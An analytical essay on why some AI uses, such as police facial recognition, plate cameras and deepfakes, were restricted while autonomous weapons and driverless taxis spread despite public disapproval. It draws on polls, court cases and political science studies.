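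Military rivalry explains countries' positions on autonomous weapons better than public opinion does. An autonomous drone can react faster than a human pilot, and it can keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link. A country that gives up these advantages under a ban while its rival keeps them is worse off than if neither had signed. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Russia argues that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary rules.

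Rivalry also affects public opinion. Jungherr and colleagues found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Voters may therefore dislike autonomous weapons in general without blaming their own government for wanting them. Horowitz noted in 2016 that the weapons were not a "hot button issue" for Americans, who would need to care much more about them before a president risked losing votes over a treaty clause.

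The states that want a treaty could write one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they now have to. A majority could adopt such a treaty, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it. Countries could also refuse to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, or leave it later, although the landmine ban did lead most countries to give up the weapon.

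American policy has regulated autonomous weapons without forbidding them. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and required senior officials to review certain weapons before the military developed them. In Geneva, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

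Nine days after the conference, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to unite the military's work on drones. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), more than a year before the experts in Geneva have to finish their draft. Many of its drones will presumably have human pilots, but by the time the draft is due, American commanders may have come to depend on weapons that the draft would limit.

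### Google and Anthropic

Opponents of military AI had an early success inside Google in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and some resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and then promised in a set of published principles not to build AI for weapons. The signatories were under 5% of the workforce, but Google needed to recruit and keep engineers whom its competitors also wanted.

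The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Employees later had less influence. In 2024 Google dismissed several dozen of them after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel. In February 2025 it dropped its promise on weapons, and two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. Like the technology companies' promises on facial recognition, this one was not legally binding, so Google could withdraw it at will.

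There is no sign that the public had become less opposed to autonomous weapons by then, but competition for military contracts and concern about China had grown. The company had made its promise mainly to satisfy employees, and broke it when it had stronger reasons to do so.

While trying to work for the military, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

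Courts have disagreed about the two designations, which the government made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

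The company's position on autonomous weapons was close to what most people tell pollsters. But the international polls asked about the weapons, not about who should decide on them. A person can oppose autonomous weapons and still believe that an elected government, rather than its supplier, should set the rules for its army. Public opinion did not decide either court case, because the judges had to rule on free speech and the government's powers over its suppliers.

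The dispute has made such refusals riskier. In 2018 Google risked little more than the contract it gave up and some goodwill at the Pentagon. After Anthropic asked for limits on two uses, the government labelled the whole company a security risk. Other suppliers with the same objections now have a reason to keep quiet about them.

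## Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in driverless taxis. People who dislike these taxis still have to share the road with them. In Pew's November 2021 survey, 44% of respondents were critical of driverless cars and 26% supported them, whereas more people favoured police facial recognition than opposed it.

Driverless cars have spread despite public disapproval. By September 2026, Waymo's service had reached 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state regulator's data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

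### A decade of fear

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has surveyed US drivers about self-driving vehicles for years. The earlier surveys below measured how many drivers would be "too afraid" to ride in one. The later ones sorted drivers into those who trusted the vehicles, those who feared them and those who were unsure, so the earlier and later results are only roughly comparable.

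| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | About 60% |

Fear of driverless cars was falling until an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). After the crash, 73% of American drivers were afraid of the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports another large rise in 2023, which no single crash explains. By 2024 only 9% of drivers trusted the technology, down from 14% in 2021, according to Kelley Blue Book. Trust rose to 13% in the 2025 survey of 888 drivers, but 53% would not choose to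 ride in a robotaxi (Puma, 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

Familiarity with automation in general did not make drivers more favorable toward driverless cars either. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation became more comfortable with fully automated trains over those years but less comfortable with robotaxis.

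YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a poll on whether people's own city or town should allow driverless taxis, which is closer to a policy question than whether they are afraid to ride in a driverless car. In May 2026, 51% of 1,112 US citizens were opposed, 31% were in favour and 18% were unsure. Opposition was 56% in an earlier poll that YouGov ran with the Economist.

Of the 2026 respondents, 7% thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than one driven by an average person, while 65% thought the human driver was safer. When asked to pick the disadvantages of a driverless taxi from a list, 59% chose technical malfunctions and 59% chose job losses for drivers. Democrats and Republicans differed little, with 31% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans very worried.

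More people wanted stricter rules for driverless cars than wanted the cars off the roads. In the YouGov survey, 71% favoured more regulation and 6% favoured less. In 2021, Rainie and colleagues found that 87% wanted driverless cars to meet higher testing standards than ordinary cars do, and 57% would find them more acceptable with a licensed driver on board.

### Views where the cars already run

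Los Angeles has had robotaxis for longer than most cities, but its residents are still wary of them. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). However, 21% of women thought driverless rides were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft.

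Regional differences are larger. In YouGov's survey, 22% of people in the West, where robotaxis first became common, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. The regional samples are small (255 and 198 people), but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. People in the West may be less worried because they have more experience with the cars, or they may have been more receptive from the start, which would be one reason companies launched there. In Texas, where Waymo operates in several cities, a June 2026 poll found support for self-driving vehicles and demand for stronger safety standards (Ardary, 2026, *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*).

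People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them than people who haven't. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable in a driverless car. Four in ten of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In another survey, of 8,567 adults, 72% of past riders were comfortable with riding alone, compared with 21% of others (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*).

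Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65 to have ridden in a robotaxi, and nervous people mostly don't book one. Even if the ride caused the whole difference, and anyone who took one would become as comfortable as past riders are, about 57% of adults would need to have ridden before a majority felt comfortable. In the survey, only 7% had. Personal experience therefore can't explain how the cars got permission to spread, although it may help to keep them on the road later.

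Three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to think so as everyone else.

### Who gets to decide

Communities mostly can't decide whether driverless cars operate on their streets. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, sets standards for how vehicles are built, investigates defects and can force recalls. States decide who or what may drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The governor appoints the people who run both agencies.

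Several states, including Texas in 2017, have barred cities from regulating driverless cars. Austin's school district later reported Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and in 2025 it asked the company to keep them off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo declined and instead issued a software recall to fix the problem. The district could complain to federal investigators, but neither it nor the city could order Waymo to take its cars off the road.

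California's cities are in much the same position. A 2024 bill would have let them regulate robotaxis, but it died in the state Assembly. San Diego's council could vote in November 2026 to end the city's licence-plate cameras because the city was the customer. A month earlier, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) had announced that anyone in San Diego could now hail a driverless ride, a service that needed no council vote.

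### Two vetoes in California

The most determined attempt to restrict driverless vehicles focused on lorries. In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), from delivery vans to the largest lorries. The Teamsters, the main lorry drivers' union, rallied for the bill, and it met little opposition in the legislature, according to NewsNation's *FAQ*. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, told KQED that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state.

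The bill was also close to what the public wanted. In the earlier Economist/YouGov poll, 79% of Americans supported requiring a human backup driver in driverless cars. That question was about cars and the sample was national, but people would probably not trust a 40-tonne lorry more than a car.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "unnecessary for the regulation and oversight of heavy-duty autonomous vehicle technology" because the DMV already had the power to write rules. FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* reports that existing rules still required a safety driver in heavy vehicles, so the veto did not put driverless lorries on the road. It left the decision with officials who could change the rule later, while the bill would have fixed it in law.

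Opponents of the bill lobbied Governor Newsom's office directly. Companies with an interest in autonomous vehicles spent at least $250,000 on lobbying and took two of his senior aides to dinner, according to an investigation by The Lever that 404 Media republished as *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*. The money may have mattered less than it appears to. StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill limiting autonomous trucks* reports that the veto surprised nobody, because one of Newsom's top business officials had publicly opposed the bill, saying it would hold back innovation. Apart from the lobbying, Newsom also had reason to care about an industry that had grown up in his state.

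Legislators tried again in 2024 with AB 2286, which, like the first bill, would have required a human operator and a report to the legislature on the technology's effects on safety and jobs (CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024)). Newsom vetoed that too, calling it nearly identical to the first and citing the example of 35 jurisdictions, including neighbouring Arizona and Nevada (Office of the Governor of California's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024)). California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote but hasn't done so for more than 40 years. The governor alone was therefore able to block a requirement that unions, a large majority of legislators and probably most voters supported.

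### San Francisco and the Cruise suspension

San Francisco's officials objected to robotaxis before the technology had spread beyond a few cities. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, asked the Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge fares across the city at any hour. The fire chief complained that driverless cars had got in the way of emergency crews dozens of times. Transport officials wanted a slower expansion, and activists disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. On 10 August the commission approved both applications by 3 votes to 1.

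San Francisco has about 2% of California's population, and the commissioners answer to a governor elected by the whole state. Even unanimous opposition in the city would therefore have been a small part of the opinion they had to consider. In contrast, when the city banned police facial recognition in 2019, its own supervisors had the power to do so.

Cruise's setback came from a crash on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, mainly on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was over whether Cruise had properly told officials about the dragging. In 2024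 the company admitted filing a false report with federal safety investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Both grounds for suspending Cruise's permit concerned Cruise's own conduct. California gives each company its own permit, and the DMV had to show only that Cruise had broken the conditions of its permit. Waymo's cars had not dragged anyone, and Waymo had not misled the department, so it continued to carry passengers on the same streets. Arizona had acted similarly after the 2018 death in Tempe, when the governor suspended Uber's testing but not its competitors'. Permit systems make it easy for regulators to punish a bad operator but give them no particular reason to consider whether the public wants the technology.

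Public opinion does not explain the suspension well. AAA found that 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, before the crash, and 66% in early 2024, after it. The DMV acted within about three weeks of the crash, based on facts about that one collision. The suspension badly damaged Cruise, which withdrew its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension removed one of the two leading robotaxi suppliers but otherwise changed little for the industry.

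### Boston and New York

In 2025, Boston councillors proposed an ordinance, supported by the Teamsters, that would require a study of driverless taxis and a human safety operator in each one. Massachusetts had not legalised cars without a driver, so Waymo couldn't have launched in Boston at the time even without the ordinance.

New York's traffic law was a similar obstacle. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited robotaxi services outside New York City. Taxi drivers and unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo's 14 cities in September 2026 did not include Boston or New York.

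Unions fought driverless vehicles in all three states. A 2012 California law told the DMV to write rules for them, so unions there needed a new law to stop the vehicles, and the governor could veto it. In New York, the companies were the ones who needed a new law. Which side needs a new law seems to matter a good deal, but the Northeast's greater hostility to the vehicles may also have helped the unions, and three states are too few to separate the two effects.

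### Why opposition had so little effect

Licence-plate cameras met slightly less opposition than driverless taxis in YouGov's 2026 polls, but nearly 300 local governments dropped the cameras. Waymo doesn't need a city as a customer, and it faced no equivalent vote in most of the places where it operates. State control of the rules on driverless cars is the best single explanation for this difference.

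Opposition to robotaxis may also be less intense. People who dislike them can take another taxi, and 54% of YouGov's respondents expected driverless cars to become widespread eventually, which perhaps makes resistance feel pointless. Gallup found that the share of people expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in October 2025, while the share who saw them as the safest option fell from 18% to 13% (Miami Herald). But 30% of YouGov's respondents were strongly opposed, which is enough people to put pressure on a local council if it had the power to act.

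Safety data probably persuaded officials more than voters. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries in 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The company did the analysis itself, and serious crashes are rare enough that the exact percentage is uncertain, but a governor can cite it when refusing a ban. Few people seem to have absorbed the finding. In 2021, 39% of Pew's respondents expected driverless cars to reduce road deaths and injuries. In 2026, only 21% of YouGov's did, though YouGov offered an explicit "not sure" option, which 29% chose.

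Organised labour was the main opponent, and this had mixed effects. The unions won the support of large majorities in California's legislature, which scattered, worried motorists could not have done on their own. But they also made it easier for the industry to present the dispute as jobs against innovation, when the public was just as concerned about malfunctions. Meanwhile, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them would consider using it.

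## What separates the uses that were restricted from those that were not

The table compares seven cases in nine rows because the EU and deepfake cases each cover two uses. The percentages come from different questions, countries and years, so small gaps between them mean little.

| Use | Disapproval | Trigger event | Who organised | Who could decide | Cost to those restricted | Outcome | Did it last? |
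|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition, US | 27% bad idea, 46% good idea | Murder of George Floyd | Civil liberties groups | City councils, state legislatures | Low where police barely used it | About two dozen bans and limits | Partly; some places reversed them |
| Companies' facial recognition | No comparable poll | Floyd protests; lawsuits against Facebook | ACLU; plaintiffs | The companies | Mostly small | Police sales paused; Facebook's tagging ended | Pauses held; Meta developed it again |
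| Licence-plate cameras, US | 46% opposed, 38% in favour | Officer misuse; access by immigration agents | Residents, local coalitions | Town councils, police chiefs | Police lost a tool they used | Nearly 300 contracts ended; most continue | Too recent to tell |
| Emotion recognition at work, EU | 70% opposed in a US poll; no EU poll | None | Data protection authorities, scientists | European Parliament and Council | Small | Ban with narrow exceptions | Yes |
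| Live facial recognition by police, EU | 55% of those with a view opposed | None | Digital rights groups | European Parliament and Council | High for police | Ban with wide exceptions | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes, US | 77% to 87% wanted forced removal | School cases; Taylor Swift images | Victims and their families | Congress, state legislatures | Small for large platforms | Federal crime and removal duty; laws in 48 states | So far |
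| Election deepfakes, US | 84% wanted a ban in campaign adverts | Robocalls imitating President Biden | State legislators, campaign groups | State legislatures, then federal judges | High for campaigns and satirists | Laws in 33 states, none from Congress | Partly; courts struck down three |
| Autonomous weapons | 61% opposed across 28 countries | None | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 128 states, by consensus | High for military powers | No restriction | Nothing to last |
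| Driverless taxis, US | 51% opposed, 31% in favour | Crashes in 2018 and 2023 | Unions | State agencies, governors | High for the companies | Spread to 14 cities; one operator suspended | No general limit to last |

Public disapproval alone is a poor predictor of which uses were restricted. Cities banned police facial recognition even though it had more supporters than opponents, while driverless taxis spread even though a majority opposed them. Political scientists have tested several other explanations on laws unrelated to AI, and each fits some of these cases.

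### Large majorities and public attention

Lax and Phillips found that salience was among the largest influences on how well state policy matched opinion, but they compared different issues at a single time. In *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, Hare and Monogan tested whether the match improves as attention to an issue grows. They measured opinion and law again in 2014 for seven of the same policies, including driving licences for undocumented immigrants, medical marijuana and assisted suicide.

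National surveys rarely include enough people from each state to measure opinion there, so Hare and Monogan estimated it. They asked 1,000 Americans about each policy and estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, education and the politics of the respondent's state. They then used each state's population figures to work out its likely opinion.

State policy matched majority opinion 42% of the time in 2008 and 52% in 2014. Over the same years, the New York Times increased its coverage of the health policies by 35% and of the immigration policies by 26%. States whose policies had come to match majority opinion tended to have larger majorities.

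This last result only just passes its statistical test. The estimated effect of a larger majority was 1.78, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 1.06, which gives a ratio of 1.68. That is enough for the one-tailed test Hare and Monogan used, which detects an effect in one direction only and requires 1.645, but not for the more common two-tailed test, which requires 1.96. They also had no comparison group of issues that the press had lost interest in, so they could not show that attention caused the improvement.

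Even a very large majority can fail to get the law it wants. In 2014, medical marijuana had majority support in all 50 states, averaging 74%, but only 46% of states allowed it.

Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010) found that, on ten prominent issues such as the death penalty and same-sex marriage, states tended to follow public opinion more often when the majority was larger. They followed it in 45% of cases when the majority was 60% or less, which is no better than chance, in 55% when it was 60% to 70%, and in 78% when it was above 90%.

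Matsusaka left out people with no opinion. Doing the same with the AI polls puts opposition at 55% for licence-plate cameras, 62% for driverless taxis and 74% for autonomous weapons, and support for the forced removal of sexual deepfakes at 94%. The near-unanimous votes on sexual deepfakes are therefore what we would expect from Matsusaka's figures. Plate cameras and driverless taxis fall in the range where American states have followed the majority about half the time. With majorities of that size, something other than opinion usually decides the outcome, so it's no surprise that the two uses fared differently.

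Public attention explains the cases less well. It fits licence-plate cameras, where cancellations multiplied as the press reported misuse by officers. But the less publicised of the two EU uses got the stricter ban. Counting newspaper stories, as some studies do to measure salience, also doesn't capture how strongly a few people feel, and that probably mattered more to San Francisco's ban than the volume of national coverage.

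### Decision makers that voters can reach

A majority should get its way more often if it can vote on the law itself or remove the person who decides. Matsusaka could test this because 24 states have the initiative, which lets citizens propose a law and put it to a public vote. Across all 500 combinations of issue and state, policy matched the majority's view 59% of the time. The match was 64% in states with the initiative and 54% in the others.

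After Matsusaka controlled for the size of the majority, population, education, region and the age of the state, the gap between states with and without the initiative grew to 18 or 19 points. It probably grew because Southern states, few of which have the initiative, followed majority opinion unusually often for other reasons. The initiative can influence policy even when nobody uses it, since legislators who expect voters to overrule them may act first.

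How judges keep their jobs also mattered. Policy matched the majority at least 61% of the time in states where judges must win re-election, compared with 45% where a governor, legislature or commission reappoints them. The gap was smaller and less certain in some versions of the analysis. Limits on campaign donations, open primaries and independent commissions to draw electoral districts made no clear difference.

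Other researchers have not consistently found the same benefit from initiatives. Lax and Phillips found none, though Matsusaka suspects that their control for legislative term limits masked it, since most states with such limits had adopted them through initiatives. On Hare and Monogan's seven issues, states with the initiative followed opinion more often than other states in 2008 but not detectably more often in 2014. In Matsusaka's own data, about a third of the state-issue combinations had too few survey respondents, so Matsusaka estimated opinion from the state's general ideology. The ten issues in the study were also unusually controversial.

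Officials, judges and companies made nearly all the decisions in the table, so the AI cases test the looser idea that disapproval has more effect when voters have more influence over whoever decides. The best evidence for it is the contrast between plate cameras, which town councils decide on, and driverless taxis, which state agencies decide on. Voters have even less influence over the federal judges who struck down election deepfake laws.

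However, officials who are close to voters can also be pressured by small groups, such as the 14 people who spoke against the cameras in Davidson County, North Carolina. Being close to voters makes officials respond to pressure, whether or not it comes from the majority. Restrictions can also happen without this closeness. The EU's legislators were much further from voters than any town council when they banned emotion recognition at work, and Amazon's customers had no vote on its sales to police.

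Whether a use is restricted also depends on which side needs a new decision, as it did for driverless cars in New York and California. Hare and Monogan accounted for a similar effect, reasoning that majorities with conservative views need a change in the law less often. These majorities were much more likely than others to get their way in 2008, but the difference was not clear in 2014.

### Organised interests and what they stood to lose

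Organised groups could also determine policy while majority opinion has little effect. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page compared how much average citizens, rich citizens, business lobbies and mass-membership groups such as unions influenced policy on 1,779 issues. Rich citizens and business lobbies had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none.

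Earlier researchers had found that federal policy agreed with the majority roughly two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page argued that this may be largely a coincidence, since average citizens often want what rich people want and may get it because rich people want it.

Their critics replied that the same overlap makes the two kinds of influence hard to separate. The political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the 1,779 issues. On the 185 where they disagreed, rich people got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Peter Enns noted that average citizens can do nearly as well as the rich even if officials listen only to the rich, because the two groups want similar things. These replies weaken the claim about rich citizens but have much less bearing on business lobbies.

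Hare and Monogan found some support for the claim about lobbies. In 2014, policy was less likely to match what the majority wanted in states where powerful interest groups opposed it. The 2008 result was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as evidence.

Businesses may have more influence over rules that get little public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied European and Japanese rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. The public rarely pays attention to these rules, so managers largely get to write them. They succeed much more through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than through campaign donations. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

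Looking back ten years later, Culpepper (2021) argued in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that groups with little money can win on issues where they attract press coverage. But reporters cover what they think people want to read, which is not always what matters most. Single companies such as Google and Amazon now have more influence than the business associations that used to represent whole industries, and a government can play such companies off against one another.

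Flock fits this account well, since it lost contracts quickly once reporters showed how officers had misused its cameras. Amazon does too, since its sales of facial recognition to police drew little notice until the ACLU publicised them. California's driverless lorries fit in part. Governor Newsom's vetoes left the rules to regulators, the kind of deference to experts that Culpepper describes. But the politics were not quiet, since the industry won despite the unions' public campaign for the safety driver bills.

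Emotion recognition is harder to reconcile with Culpepper's rule. The public paid little attention to it, yet the companies that sold it failed to prevent restrictions, probably because those still in the market were too small to lobby effectively.

Whether a use was restricted matches how much the groups facing restriction stood to lose better than it matches the polls. San Francisco's police gave up almost nothing when the city banned their use of facial recognition, while New York's police relied on the technology and have kept it. The large platforms lost little under the rules on sexual deepfakes, but the military powers would lose an advantage under a ban on autonomous weapons.

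Licence-plate cameras are the main exception, since San Diego's council voted to end cameras that its police used to solve crimes.

The cost column may be biased. Whoever fills it in already knows the outcome, and may judge a restriction cheap because the other side gave in. IBM and Amazon never published how much their sales to police were worth. A fair test would need cost estimates made before each decision.

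### Whose attention Congress follows

The studies discussed so far measured opinion on subjects other than AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined AI but measured attention rather than opinion. Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and, to represent the news media, 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

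Schiff then used keyword lists to sort the messages by subject. One list covered innovation and economic growth, another covered ethics (such as bias and transparency), and a third covered competition with other countries. A tweet could belong to several subjects or none.

To see who influenced whom, Schiff modelled how each group's weekly number of messages normally changes from one week to the next, then tested whether another group's number explained some of the remaining variation. When the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets that week, or 22.4% above its usual level. A similar rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4% more from the public, which is some evidence that the public led.

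| Subject of the public's tweets | Change in Congress's tweets on the same subject | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The pattern was much the same in a second model, in which the public, Congress and the newspaper could all influence one another after delays of up to two weeks. Schiff concluded that the public draws Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic promise, but not to its ethics.

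The conclusion about ethics is weaker than it looks. The estimated effects were 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics. Based on the p-values, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.19. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance. Members of Congress sent only 413 tweets about AI ethics in three years, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

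The trends are better evidence that something else drove Congress's interest in ethics. The share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the share of the public's rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%.

People who use the hashtag #AI also don't represent the public well. Many of them probably work in technology or promote it, which would explain why they wrote nearly four times as often about innovation as about ethics. A resident angry about a police camera would have little reason to add the hashtag. The counts also don't distinguish tweets praising AI from tweets criticizing it. The models leave out events such as scandals and crimes, which can lead the public and Congress to discuss the same thing in the same week without either influencing the other.

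Schiff acknowledges most of these limits and notes that an earlier study of 100 policy topics did not find that the general public led Congress. The data also end in 2019, before chatbots made AI a common topic. Congress is only one of the bodies in the table, and it acted on only one of the nine uses. Schiff's results therefore help explain how AI reaches the national agenda but are of little use in explaining why a town cancels a contract.

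### What nine cases can tell apart

The table has too few rows to separate these explanations statistically. Even a yes-or-no score on just five factors (a large majority, public attention, a decision maker within reach, strong organised opponents and a high cost) allows 32 combinations, and nine uses can fill at most nine of them. The factors also overlap, since those with the most to lose from a restriction usually organise the hardest against it.

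Comparing two similar uses is more informative than comparing all nine. Comparing sexual and election deepfakes rules out public opinion as the explanation and suggests that free speech rules caused the court losses. But those rules don't fully explain why Congress acted only on sexual deepfakes, because the two kinds also have different victims and politicians use election deepfakes themselves.

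The same EU institutions handled live facial recognition and emotion recognition in the same years, so how easily voters could reach decision makers can't explain the different results. Governments' interest in live facial recognition and the weak science behind emotion recognition could each explain them, but the negotiations don't show how much each reason mattered.

Licence-plate cameras and driverless taxis met similar opposition in the same country and year. The most obvious difference between them is which level of government decides, but driverless taxis also provide a service to their riders, while the main benefit of cameras to people living nearby is the hope of less crime. Measuring how much the level of government matters would require a state that lets its cities regulate robotaxis.

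Cases with trigger events had every kind of outcome. Driverless cars kept spreading after two serious crashes, while the EU banned emotion recognition at work without any scandal. Scandals determined when many restrictions came, but they predict much less well whether a use will be restricted at all.

The table can't show whether disapproval is necessary for a restriction, because it has no uses that almost everyone likes. Perhaps a determined group could get a council to drop a popular tool as easily as an unpopular one. The bans on police facial recognition hint that it could, at least for a while. The table also leaves out uses that never became controversial enough for pollsters to ask about, and the conclusions may not hold for those.

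### Opinion as an outer limit

A sceptic could read the whole table as showing that public opinion only rules out extremes, and that officials, courts and companies decide everything in between for their own reasons. The political scientist V. O. Key argued something similar in 1961, comparing public opinion to dikes that channel what a government does without steering it.

Much of the evidence fits the view that public opinion limits what politicians can do. Politicians banned police facial recognition without much public demand, and some later repealed the bans with no sign of a backlash. Opinion mattered most visibly on sexual deepfakes, where, as this view would predict, hardly anyone was willing to oppose restrictions publicly.

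However, the limits must be very wide, because governments are developing autonomous weapons even though most people in most countries oppose them. If a use that 61% of people reject falls within the limits, the theory rules out very little. Its defenders can also fit it to any outcome by drawing the limit just beyond whatever a government did.

Licence-plate cameras are the clearest evidence that public disapproval can influence these decisions. In San Diego, residents' fears swayed a council member who had repeatedly voted for the cameras. The council was free to keep them, as most customers of the supplier, Flock, did.

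The sceptic's reading is therefore probably right about national governments, the police and the military, but less likely to be right about town councils. Polls in a few hundred towns with Flock contracts could test whether councils respond to residents. If they do, towns with 65% opposition should cancel more often than towns with 45%, whereas the rates should be about the same if public opinion only sets wide limits on what councils do. The Institute for Justice already lists the towns that cancelled, but the available polls on the cameras are national.

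## What the record suggests about opinion on frontier AI risk

Few people can point to a local effect of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Pollsters instead ask how fast companies should develop AI, or whether it could threaten humanity. The answers reflect general unease more than disapproval of a specific use, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for plate cameras or driverless taxis.

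### What people said in late 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

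Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 35% who were only somewhat concerned. People can reasonably be concerned about a small chance of extinction, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled a few months earlier thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The dates and samples also differ, but the difference in question wording probably explains most of the gap.

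When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments.

When Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Because the question included that tradeoff, its result is harder to dismiss than most. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

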